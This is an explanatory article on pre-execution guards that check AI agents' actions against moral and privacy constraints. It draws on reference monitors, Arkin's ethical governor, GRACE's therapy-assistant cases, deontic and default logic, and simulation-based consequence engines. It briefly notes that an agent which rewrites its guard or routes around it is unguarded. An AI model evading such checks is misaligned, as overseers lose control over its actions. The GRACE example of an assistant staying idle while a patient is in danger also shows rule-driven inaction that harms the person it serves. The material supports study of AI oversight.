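# Checking before execution that an agent's action is morally permissible and does not disclose protected data

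## The check between an agent's choice and its execution

A guard is a component of an AI agent that examines an action after the agent has chosen it and lets it run only if it satisfies a stated condition. The condition may be technical, such as that a command must not delete files outside a given folder, or moral, such as that a phone call must not reveal where a patient is. Engineers have worked on technical conditions for half a century. Work on moral conditions is newer and much less settled, partly because people disagree about morality. Another reason is that a machine represents an action as a string of text or a number to dial, and it is often hard to tell from that whether the action fits a moral description such as "revealing where a patient is".

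*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, whereas earlier systems mostly answered questions or asked permission at each step. In its running example, an assistant manages a research-group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests. Approving each action herself would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, but if she only reviews the record occasionally, she might learn of a leaked draft long after it went out. Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to set rules and limits in advance and specify when the agent must hand a matter back to her. An automatic check, or guard, is one way to enforce such rules while the agent runs.

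### The loop and the guard's place in it

Most agents, whether robots or language models with access to tools, run in a loop. In each round the agent receives an observation (a user's message, a sensor reading, a reply from a website), updates its internal state and chooses an action. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, write the round as two equations:

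*b*ₜ = *u*(*b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)  and  *a*ₜ = π(*b*ₜ)

Here *o*ₜ is the observation at step *t*, and *b*ₜ is the internal state, which for a chatbot includes the conversation so far. The function *u* updates the state, and the policy π maps the state to an action *a*ₜ. In this basic loop, the agent executes whatever action the policy outputs.

A guard checks the output of the policy π, which is now only a *proposed action*, one the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. If the proposed action passes the check, it runs unchanged. If it fails, nothing runs, and the agent must choose again or take an alternative that the guard supplies.

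Because the guard checks an action before the agent executes it, the guard can still prevent harm but has no effects to inspect. It has only the proposed action, the condition, and its observations so far, which usually cover a small part of the situation. For example, it must predict whether dialling a certain number will bring an ambulance to the right place.

### Moral terms and error terms

The vocabulary for moral conditions comes from deontic logic, the logic of permission and obligation. An action is *permissible* if one may do it, *forbidden* (or impermissible) if it is not permissible, and *obligatory* if omitting it is forbidden, so each term can be defined using any of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes a traditional scheme with two further statuses. An action is *omissible* if one may leave it undone, and *optional* if one may either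 do it or leave it undone. Much of what an agent ordinarily does is optional.

A guard tests an action against a *permissibility constraint*, not against morality itself. The constraint is a condition that somebody has written down or that another component has derived from written rules. It usually refers to *action types*, morally relevant descriptions that many concrete actions can fall under, such as "protects the patient's location". One concrete action can fall under several descriptions. For example, a call to an ambulance service may both report a danger and reveal where the patient is, and the verdict will then depend on which of these the constraint mentions.

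Whether an action satisfies the written constraint and whether it is morally permissible are separate questions, and the guard's errors are defined only by the first. A *false pass* is an action that violates the constraint but runs anyway. A *false block* is an action that satisfies the constraint but that the guard stops. If the constraint is a bad one, a guard that never makes either error will still reliably let wrong actions through and stop right ones. Baum and colleagues list failures of specification, where the person wrote down the wrong thing, separately from failures of compliance, where the agent departed from what the person wrote, and they assign responsibility differently in the two cases.

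Each error rate means little without the other, because a guard can avoid all false passes by blocking every action, or all false blocks by allowing every action. The right balance depends on how much damage each kind of error does in the particular deployment. A guard can also *abstain*, or give no verdict, when its evidence does not settle the question. This avoids a wrong verdict but leaves the decision to a person or another system, which may have to make it quickly.

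### The reference monitor

The classic statement of this kind of compulsory check in computer security is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). It reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel worried most about authorized users writing programs to reach files above their clearance, which locks and guarded cables cannot prevent.

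The panel recommended building on the concept of a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the allowed operations, such as "read" or "write", in the cells.

Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that puts the concept into practice:

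- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

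GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did badly against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was doing a job on the user's behalf. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to test completely. Teams of testers had already broken into the system, but he put little weight on such tests as evidence of safety, because a team's failure to break in leaves the system's security unknown.

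All three requirements make sense for the guard of an AI agent. An agent that can rewrite its guard, or reach a tool by a route the guard does not cover, is effectively unguarded. The table of permitted operations is harder to apply to agents. A computer can detect that a program is trying to read a file and look up in the table whether it may. But someone has to judge whether each message or call fits a description such as "protects the patient's location", because the description does not name an operation.

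Anderson noted that the reference monitor also presupposes correct identification of every user, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware. A moral check relies on assumptions too, and the next design depends mostly on them.

### Arkin's ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) adds a moral and legal check to the control software of a simulated military robot. The check sits between the robot's controller, which proposes a response, and the motors and weapons that would carry it out. The name refers to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had proposed the wider project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

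The governor applies two sets of constraints, prohibitions and obligations, drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A lethal action may go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. A further routine must also find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected collateral damage within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

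In one demonstration, a simulated drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. The controller proposes to fire, as the researchers had set it to do for any identified enemy so that the governor would have an attack to stop. A separate module turns the sensor and map data into statements, including that the drone has identified the target and that the target is near a cultural landmark, in this case the cemetery. Together, these two statements trigger a prohibition. The governor suppresses the attack, the drone resumes its mission, and the planning software receives the constraint that caused the suppression.

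The logic of that verdict is very simple, but it is hard to obtain true statements to feed into it. Arkin and colleagues made what they called a major assumption, that a robot can accurately tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones and attach a measure of certainty to the result. The demonstration therefore supports only the claim that the governor applies its rules when given correct statements. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

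The drone could also fall back on holding fire, which was acceptable in the funeral scenario, but doing nothing may not be acceptable for a therapist.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) to wrap around agents of almost any design. They argue that current agents handle practical and moral considerations together in a single policy, often a neural network, so nobody can see which consideration prevailed in a given case or correct the moral part without changing the rest. GRACE divides the work among three modules.

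The *moral module* reads each observation for morally relevant facts, applies explicit rules to them and derives a set of permitted action types. The *decision-making module* contains the original agent and picks the action that best serves the agent's goal within that set. The *guard* then checks whether the picked action really falls under a permitted type. With Φ for the set of permitted types and *p*ₜ for the proposed action, one round looks like this:

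Φ = MoralModule(*o*ₜ),  *p*ₜ = DecisionModule(Φ, *o*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = Guard(*p*ₜ, Φ, *o*ₜ)

The guard thus does not determine what belongs in Φ. A *moral adviser* outside the loop observes what the agent does. The adviser may be a human overseer, a committee of experts or some other source of moral judgment. When it finds a fault, it names the type of action the agent should have taken and the reason for it.

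Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with TherapAI, a hypothetical therapy assistant built on a language model. They note that they are not endorsing hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. TherapAI's rules include protecting patients' private information. This information is *protected data*, meaning that it must not reach certain recipients because of a rule, a promise or a social norm.

A depressed patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The message goes first to the moral module, which identifies where the patient will soon be and classifies that location as private, so the rule on private information applies. The assistant's other rule, which concerns patients' wishes, does not apply because the patient has made no explicit request. The only permitted type of action is protecting the location.

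The decision-making module then receives that set. The obvious response would be to alert the emergency services and tell them where the patient is going, but this would reveal the location. The module finds no adequate response that the constraint allows, so it may default to proposing no action. The guard compares this proposal with the one permitted type, detects no disclosure, and passes it, so the assistant does nothing.

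The moral adviser comes in only at this point, objecting that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module checks the set of actions it had issued and finds that reporting was not in it. The fault therefore lies with the rules, not with the decision-making module or the guard, so the moral module adds a rule on reporting foreseeable harm that takes priority over the privacy rule.

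The guard made no error under the definitions above. The constraint was to protect the location, and doing nothing satisfied it, so this was not a false pass. If the assistant had proposed the emergency call, the guard would have blocked it, and that would not have been a false block. Either verdict would be correct, but if the adviser is right, either would leave the patient worse off. The correction also came too late for him because it depended on somebody watching afterwards, as nothing in the guard's verdict indicated a problem.

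In this example, the assistant could also have kept the patient talking or given him the number of a crisis line, without telling anyone else where he was. Jahn and colleagues say only that the agent might choose to do nothing. The example is enough to show how the adviser's feedback repairs a rule, but it is very weak evidence of how well such a guard works. The paper reports no empirical evaluation. It mentions two separate proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) and one for language models, and leaves to future work any measurement of reliability, the computation required and the performance an agent loses under moral guidance.

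The scenario also gives little detail about how the guard could establish that nobody would learn the protected fact. GRACE leaves the guard's internal design open, and Jahn and colleagues allow that the comparison may be easy and exact in some settings and "probabilistic at best" in others. Even doing nothing might disclose the fact, although no message leaves the system, because a relative who expects to hear from the assistant every evening might draw conclusions from its silence. A phone call that never mentions the park might also give it away. Even if the guard could rule out disclosure, an action that passed its check might not help a patient on his way to the park.

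## Writing a moral constraint that can be checked

The therapy assistant did nothing for its patient because its constraint mentioned his location but not his safety. A better constraint must be precise enough for a program to check, and it must match what morality requires closely enough for the check to be useful. GRACE has a fairly complete method for writing one, but applying it by hand to a second therapy case reveals a gap.

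### From operations to action types

The operations an agent can perform, which Jahn and colleagues call *primitive actions*, are poorly suited to expressing moral rules. They point out that people have reasons to respect privacy but no reasons concerning one particular string of text. A rule about strings would have to list every sentence, in every language, that reveals the park, and each patient would need a new list.

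GRACE therefore adds two levels above the primitive action. A *macro action* is a course of action over time, written as an alternating sequence of states and primitive actions, *s*₀ *a*₁ *s*₁ *a*₂ and so on. For example, dialling a number, getting an answer, giving an address and seeing an ambulance set out would be one macro action. A *macro action type*, or action type for short, is a predicate that is true or false of any such sequence. It has to be decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether it holds, and GRACE expresses it as a logical formula, preferably in a logic that can refer to time.

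The guard's task is to connect the lowest level with the highest. Jahn and colleagues write

*a* ⊨ₛ φ

for "action *a*, in state *s*, satisfies type φ". The state matters because the same operation can satisfy a type on one occasion and not on another. A call to a given number reports the danger only if the number reaches an emergency service.

Jahn and colleagues do not define the relation exactly, because one action rarely determines everything that follows it. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) define it for a toy world in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, which presents an earlier version of the design. They identify a type with the set of all action sequences that would realize it from the current state. An action satisfies the type if it is the first step of at least one of those sequences. They assume that somebody supplies the set of first steps for every type and state.

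This definition works tolerably for "report the danger", because dialling the emergency number begins at least one sequence that ends in a report, even if the assistant might still hang up. It works badly for "protect the location", because almost every step before the one that discloses the location would pass. Opening an e-mail to a stranger would pass, for example, because it begins many sequences in which the assistant never mentions the park.

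*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) treats moral goals and moral constraints differently. For a moral goal, such as rescuing someone, a trained policy picks the best action in each state, and only that action fulfills the duty. For a moral constraint, such as not pushing anyone, any action that keeps the probability of a violation low enough fulfills the duty, and the agent may choose among those actions.

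Dargasz also draws on a distinction from the theory of programs that limits what any guard can enforce. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, so every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can violate it because the good thing may still happen later. Dargasz imagines people who have fallen into water and cannot get out, but who never drown. An agent that has ignored them for an hour has not yet broken a duty to eventually pull them out. "Report the danger" has the same defect without a deadline, since the assistant could keep postponing the call and no check would ever fail. A guard can enforce "Report the danger before doing anything else" by blocking every other action until the assistant has made the report.

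### Reasons, default rules and priorities

The constraint also has to determine which types of action the agent may choose from in a given situation. Hard limits are the simplest method, but they fail when duties conflict. In Dargasz's toy world, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by walking into them and pull people out of the water. If the rules forbid both pushing anyone and letting anyone drown, the robot may have no permissible action when one person blocks its way to another who is drowning.

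GRACE instead uses a theory of the philosopher John Horty. Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, models reasons with default logic, whose rules support a conclusion unless something defeats them. A reason, in this sense, is a fact that counts for or against doing something. GRACE's *reason theory* is a triple ⟨R, D, <⟩:

- R is a set of reasons with blanks in them, such as Sensitive(X), "X is sensitive information about the patient".
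- D is a set of default rules leading from a reason to an action type, such as Sensitive(X) → Protect(X).
- The relation < is a priority order over the rules. It is partial, so some pairs of rules may have no ranking.

For each message, the moral module fills in the blanks in the rules, keeps the rules whose reasons hold, and carries over their priorities. For example, "protect sensitive information" becomes "protect the fact that he is going to the park".

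The module must then find out which rules to act on together. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues set out Horty's test for a candidate set of rules, S. Relative to S, a rule is

- *triggered* if its reason follows from the known facts and the conclusions of S;
- *conflicted* if the known facts and the conclusions of S rule out its own conclusion;
- *defeated* if a triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion incompatible with its own.

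A rule is *binding* relative to a set of rules S if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. S is a *proper scenario*, or proper set for short, if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. The known facts include which duties clash. Two duties clash in a state if no available next action satisfies both.

A theory can have several proper sets, which should be kept separate because applying plausible rules of inference to conflicting duties can produce absurd ones. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) illustrates this. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. Meeting Sam entails "meeting Sam or throwing him into a canal", so it seems you ought to do one or the other. But you ought not to meet him, so it follows that you ought to throw him into a canal.

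Default logic is one of several options. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) describes a related family of logics for norms. One of them underlies DAPRECO, a legal knowledge base that encodes much of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The worked example below depends on the details of Horty's test, but any formalism for conflicting duties needs a rule for what happens to a duty that is overridden.

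### The patient who asks for no intervention

After the correction in the first scenario, the therapy assistant has three rules:

- Privacy: Sensitive(X) → Protect(X)
- Wishes: Wish(X) → Follow(X)
- Reporting: ForeseeableHarm(X) → Report(X)

The wishes rule and the reporting rule both outrank the privacy rule, and neither outranks the other.

In the second scenario, the patient again writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself, but now he asks the assistant not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. Protecting his location is compatible with leaving him alone. It is incompatible with an effective report, which would have to include the location, and here the reporting rule wins. Reporting is also incompatible with leaving him alone, and no priority settles that conflict. The moral module therefore returns two permitted types:

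Φ = {Follow(no intervention), Report(self-harm)}

The priority is missing by accident, not because anyone judged that a request to be left alone counts for as much as a life. The adviser's correction ranked reporting above only the rules that the first scenario had triggered, and the wishes rule was not among them.

Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the decision-making module, which may consider its therapeutic purpose, how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would succeed. In their example, the module proposes to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. The 2024 design would pick one of the proper sets at random. Dargasz defends random choice as a way to avoid the fate of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. Both approaches raise concerns. Jahn and colleagues built GRACE to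 take moral reasoning out of an opaque policy, yet here that policy determines whether anyone looks for the patient.

A better rule about wishes might remove the conflict. Nair and Horty distinguish two ways a reason can lose. A stronger reason for the opposite conclusion *rebuts* it, whereas an *undercutting* consideration means it no longer counts as a reason. Suppose Eric reports that Tweety is a bird, and you then learn that Eric cannot tell birds from other things. His report is no longer a reason to think Tweety is a bird, but you have no evidence that Tweety is not one. A clinician might similarly see a request made in an acute crisis as a poor guide to what the patient wants. The wishes rule would then need a further premise, such as "the patient is currently able to decide", and the conflict would disappear whenever that premise was false. In some places the law on reporting danger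 may also decide the matter.

### What should count as passing

In GRACE, a proposed action passes if it satisfies at least one permitted type. The second scenario needs such a rule because no action can both report the danger and leave the patient alone. Jahn and colleagues do not test the rule on bad proposals, and the cases and repairs that follow are not theirs.

Suppose a patient mentions his home address and asks the assistant not to bring up his family. The privacy rule and the wishes rule both apply and are compatible, so both types go into the permitted set. If the assistant then proposes a message that gives the address to a stranger but leaves out the family, the message satisfies the wishes type but not the privacy type. It still passes if "some" is read literally as "at least one".

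The 2024 design avoids this with a stricter rule. It picks one proper set and requires the action to satisfy every type in it. On the ordinary day, the only proper set contains both rules, so the message fails.

The park case is harder. Suppose the assistant proposes to tell a stranger that the patient will be there this afternoon, without mentioning the danger. The stranger has no reason to interfere, so the message respects the patient's request and passes under GRACE's rule. It also passes under the stricter rule. Horty's test yields two proper sets here, {wishes} and {reporting}, and the privacy rule is in neither. A triggered rule defeats a weaker one even if the agent does not act on the stronger, so the reporting rule defeats the privacy rule even when the assistant has decided not to report. The assistant then has no duty of confidentiality left.

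Letting a rule defeat another only when the agent acts on it would repair this but undermine the priorities. In the first message, the patient made no request. If the assistant already had the reporting rule at that point, the set {privacy} would become proper, because the reporting rule is outside the set and could no longer defeat anything. The assistant could then protect the location and do nothing, which is the mistake the adviser corrected.

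A repair in two stages does better. The moral module first finds the proper sets exactly as before. It then goes through the triggered rules that each set lacks, highest priority first, and adds any whose conclusion is compatible with everything already there. The set {wishes} becomes {wishes, privacy}, while {reporting} stays as it is. With S⁺ for a set enlarged in this way, the acceptance rule is:

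*a* passes in *s* if and only if there is an S⁺ such that *a* ⊨ₛ φ for every type φ that S⁺ requires.

The message to the stranger now fails because it breaks one set's privacy rule and the other set's requirement to report the danger.

{reporting} still allows an assistant to post a public appeal naming the patient and the park, which may well succeed in reporting the danger. This is because "protect the location" is all or nothing, so it lapses for everybody once the emergency service has to know. The type should also name the recipient, as in Protect(location, recipient). Filling in the blanks then produces a separate rule for each possible recipient. Reporting defeats only the rule that would keep the location from the emergency service, and the rules for everyone else still apply. With types this fine, even the 2024 rule would stop the message to the stranger. Adding rules back still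 helps where the types are coarser, which they often will be, since nobody can foresee every distinction that a conflict will require. Both repairs are sketches, and both depend on the module correctly judging which duties are compatible.

### Ethical principles as tests on plans

GRACE takes its rules from whoever advises it. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) instead turns six principles from moral philosophy into tests. The tests apply to whole plans, because a step that looks bad in isolation may be necessary for a good result later.

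The model describes the world with a set of variables and includes the agent's possible actions, events that occur on their own at fixed times, and a goal. Each action and each fact has a numerical moral value, which is negative if the action or fact is bad. A harm is a fact with a negative value. The table lists, for each principle, what a checker needs to know beyond the moral values and the course of the plan, and how hard the check is.

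| Principle | A plan is permissible if | The check also needs | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | nothing further | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher total value than its final state | the alternatives | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not remove any harm from the final state | the causes of each harm | co-NP-complete |
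| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any harm in its final state | the alternatives | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to the agent's goal | causes and the agent's goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | no action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the final state has positive total value | causes and the agent's goal | co-NP-complete |

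"Polynomial time" means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. For a co-NP-complete check, a single bad combination proves that the plan fails, but no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst case. To determine whether a plan causes a harm, the checker may have to work out what would have happened without each possible subset of its actions, and a plan of 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. PSPACE-complete checks are probably harder still, because they also search through other plans. These results describe the worst case as problems grow. When a guard examines one proposed action by itself, the do-no-harm test only has to compare that action with doing nothing.

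Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Pulling the lever is permissible under every principle except do-no-harm and the Asimovian one, while pushing the man is permissible only under the utilitarian principle. Doing nothing is always permissible under do-no-harm. The Asimovian principle permits no plan in either version, because each plan leads to a harm that the other would avoid.

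The same results would hold for the therapy assistant. A guard based on do-no-harm would always let it stay idle. Under the Asimovian principle, idleness would be impermissible if a call could save the patient, but the call would also be impermissible if losing his privacy counted as a harm. The utilitarian principle could decide between the two if someone had assigned a number to each. But like the other tests that consider consequences, it evaluates only the final state. A harm that the agent causes and later undoes is therefore not counted unless the modeller adds a fact recording that it happened.

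Double effect and the ban on instrumental harm seem closest to how many people think about such cases, but checking them requires knowing the agent's intentions. Lindner and colleagues can get these from the goal, which their planning model states explicitly. A guard around a language model usually receives a tool call and perhaps some text about its purpose, which may not reflect what produced the call.

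### Constraints that an idle system satisfies

The assistant's idleness in the first scenario is an example of what logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. A system that never collects data satisfies the rule "if the system collects data, the person has consented." A system can also satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing. Showing that a set of constraints is consistent therefore does not show whether a useful system could comply with it.

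Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, came across a clear example. Financial digital phenotyping means inferring a person's mental state from financial records. People with bipolar disorder may spend more during a manic episode, for instance. Adedeji and colleagues wrote ethical requirements for such a system as logical formulas:

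- Consent is valid only if the participant has the capacity to give it, is adequately informed and acts voluntarily.
- After a participant withdraws, consent is invalid at all later times.
- The system must not collect or use data without valid consent.
- It must not collect identifying details, such as the names of shops, unless the research needs them.
- A responsible system is fair, mitigates bias and produces no discriminatory outcomes.

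A further formula states that an overseeing agent is ethical only if every system it supervises meets all of these.

Z3, a program that searches for an assignment of values that makes a set of formulas true, found one for these formulas, so the requirements do not contradict each other. But in that assignment, the system neither collected nor used data, nobody withdrew, and the agent supervised nothing.

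Adedeji and colleagues regard this as the expected result of a consistency check, and they added two kinds of test. First, they described a violation of each requirement, such as collecting data without valid consent, and used Z3 to confirm that every violation contradicted the formulas. Second, they described data collection that met all the requirements and confirmed that the formulas allowed it.

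Only the positive test addresses the worry about vacuity, because constraints that forbade all data collection would pass every violation test. The violation tests are weaker than they look. Each describes something that one of the formulas already rules out, so passing mainly confirms that the formula means what its writers intended. The single positive test covered data collection and does not show whether a participant could withdraw, or an agent could supervise a working system, without breaking some rule.

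A single formula can also be satisfied vacuously. The fairness requirement makes fairness a necessary condition for a system to count as "responsible", but no other formula requires a system to be responsible. A discriminatory system can therefore satisfy the fairness requirement by not counting as responsible.

For the therapy assistant, positive tests would be concrete cases with known answers. If the patient announces his plan and makes no request, the constraint must permit a call that gives the emergency service his location and must forbid doing nothing. The original privacy constraint gets both wrong, and somebody could have found that out with these tests before any patient wrote in. Such a test suite takes little work, but it covers only the cases its writers thought of.

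### Moral relevance without a complete list

Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, argue that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one context and against it, or not at all, in another. On the strongest version of this view, no set of general principles captures what matters morally. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, discuss the particularist claim that even the colour of someone's shoelaces could be a reason in a suitable context. It could be one if, say, a patient and his therapist had agreed that red laces mean he is having a bad day. If anything can matter, nobody can list the morally relevant facts in advance, and a guard that relies on such a list will miss some of them, however thoroughly it is tested.

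McKeever and Ridge object that this view makes pain and shoelace colour look morally on a par. Some particularists reply that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour is not, but McKeever and Ridge find most versions of that distinction either implausible or too weak to help. They would rather give up the idea that every consideration can be a reason.

Horty's theory offers a different reply, because its default rules allow a fact to be a reason in one context and not in another. For example, Eric's word supports a conclusion until you learn that he is unreliable, and a general rule about testimony, together with what undercuts it, explains both situations. Further default rules can set the priorities, so these can depend on context too. General rules can therefore lie behind reasons that vary with context. But GRACE depends on a stronger claim, which a particularist would deny. Jahn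 and colleagues say that what counts as a reason usually stays the same from one setting to another, and that new settings mostly add new ways for it to be defeated.

The list need not be complete at the start, because the agent can learn from its mistakes. In the 2024 design, the agent begins with no rules. When it acts wrongly, a *moral judge*, the counterpart of GRACE's moral adviser, gives it the type of action it should have taken, φ, and the reason, X. The agent adds the rule X → φ and ranks it above every rule it had just acted on. For example, if it waits at the bridge while someone drowns, it learns to put rescue first. People correct each other in this way all the time, and doing so is much easier than writing a complete moral code.

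This answers only part of the objection. The design assumes a fixed set of facts that the agent can recognize and a fixed set of action types. The judge's feedback must use those, so correction can produce new rules but cannot add new facts or action types to either set.

It can also produce contradictions. Suppose the judge decides in a later case that the robot should have waited, for reasons particular to that case. The robot would then rank waiting above rescue and rescue above waiting, which no consistent order allows. An adviser can avoid this by naming a more specific reason, since GRACE lets reasons combine several facts, but the adviser has to notice what made the case different. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. For their first implementation they planned an automatic judge that follows hand-written rules, so somebody would again have to write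 the list in advance.

This matters more for agents that deal with a wider range of situations. A service that only books appointments will meet few morally surprising facts, and its advisers can probably keep up with them. But a therapy assistant's patients may tell it about anything. If its moral module has no term for shoelaces, it can't represent the adviser's correction about the red ones until an engineer adds the term.

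## Deciding by logic and simulation whether an action satisfies the constraint

Suppose the therapy assistant's moral module has the right rules and permits only one type of action, reporting the danger. The assistant proposes to dial a number. The guard can check the number against a list of emergency numbers and get a definite answer almost at once. But it cannot look up whether the call will help the patient, because that depends on whether somebody answers, whether the assistant names the right park and how far away the nearest ambulance is.

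Checking the number requires a correct list but no prediction, while judging whether the call will help requires predicting what several people will do over the next half hour. Most methods for deciding whether an action satisfies a constraint fall between these two, and the further ahead a method predicts, the more assumptions about the world it needs.

### Exact checks

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much exact checks can achieve for shell commands, the lines of text that tell an operating system to run a program. His verifier makes three checks before a command runs:

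- The shell's own parser accepts the grammar of the command.
- The program that the command names exists on the machine.
- Every option in the command appears in the program's help text.

The benchmark contains 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 are valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi made the rest by adding one of four errors to a command: a nonexistent program name, broken grammar, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option.

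The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and blocked 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks on grammar and program names caught half of all the errors with no false blocks. That result is partly circular, because Althoubi used the same two checks to confirm which commands were invalid. All 198 false blocks came from the check on options, where the verifier had failed to extract a valid option from the help text.

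Althoubi then made the verifier abstain, and so let the command run, on one ambiguous form, a single dash followed by several letters, which may be one option or several run together. False blocks fell from 10.0% to 7.0%. The verifier caught as many errors as before, but only because none of the damaged commands had that form. In real use, some errors probably would take that form, and the verifier would miss them.

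The benchmark also contains four invalid commands for every valid one, a ratio that a competent agent is unlikely to produce. Althoubi tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid. If one command in a hundred were invalid, about nine in ten of the commands that the full verifier stopped would be valid. He therefore suggests that only the exact checks should block a command, and that a suspicious option should only produce a warning.

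The verifier tests validity, not morality, so a correctly written command that deletes every patient's records would pass. Althoubi acknowledges this and also assumes that the agent is not trying to evade the check.

A second experiment compared edits to program files that quoted the code to be replaced with edits that gave line numbers. After the file had shifted by a single line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the code exactly never changed the wrong place, because they failed with an error when the quotation did not match. The same principle could apply to moral checks on a therapy assistant's messages. The guard has nothing to compare if a proposed message is addressed only to "contact 3", but if the message gives both a name and a number, the guard can stop it when the two do not belong together.

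### Simulating the consequences

An exact check on one proposed action cannot reveal that doing nothing is dangerous. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a component that can, which they call a *consequence engine*. It works like this:

1. The robot obtains its own position and heading and those of the people nearby.
2. For each action the robot could take next, a simulator predicts what would happen to the robot and to the others.
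3. The engine scores the danger to each of them, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for falling into a hole.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it outputs those that are least dangerous for the human.
5. The robot's controller chooses from the actions it receives.

In their example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

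| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The engine selects "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person to keep her out of the hole. The engine scores standing still like any other action, and here it scores badly. In the first park scenario, by contrast, the assistant's guard checked doing nothing only against the privacy rule.

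Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One robot, A, used the engine, and others stood in for people. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square that the stand-ins could not detect. A motion-tracking system supplied each robot's position, and a laptop simulated ten seconds ahead for each action, about 600 times faster than real time. The engine ran twice a second, which left time to simulate about 30 actions, so A considered moving to points on a small grid around the hole and its goal. Instead of the simple rule above, the researchers used a numerical score that drew A towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any robot in danger.

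On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, A intercepted it and turned it away in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. When two stand-ins headed for the hole at once, A saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. It saved neither in roughly four runs out of ten.

In one failure the researchers describe, the engine favoured neither stand-in, and A tried to rescue both and reached neither. This is a physical version of Buridan's ass. The successes were due to noise, because the robots started at slightly different times and places and the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other. Picking one stand-in at random and sticking with it would probably have saved more of them, but the engine recalculated every half second without committing A to its last choice.

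The trials show that a simple robot can simulate and compare outcomes quickly enough to act on them. They are weaker evidence of how good such predictions would be in ordinary life, because the programmers had put the hole into the simulator beforehand, A could not respond to changes in its surroundings, and the stand-ins drove straight ahead unless something was in the way.

### Proving that the guard follows its rules

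*Model checking* is more thorough than trials, which cover only the situations that somebody sets up. A program explores every possible execution of a system and tests whether a logical property holds in all of them. The system must have a manageable number of states, because no method can decide this for every program.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could handle. They replaced the arena with a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

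They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They therefore proved the weaker claim that if the robot's records showed a human in danger and a safe path to that human, the human did not end up in the hole.

This property was proved for both humans, yet a further calculation put the probability that the second human fell into the hole at 0.71875. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole happened to lie between the robot and the second human. There was then no safe path, so the property's condition was not met and it held largely vacuously.

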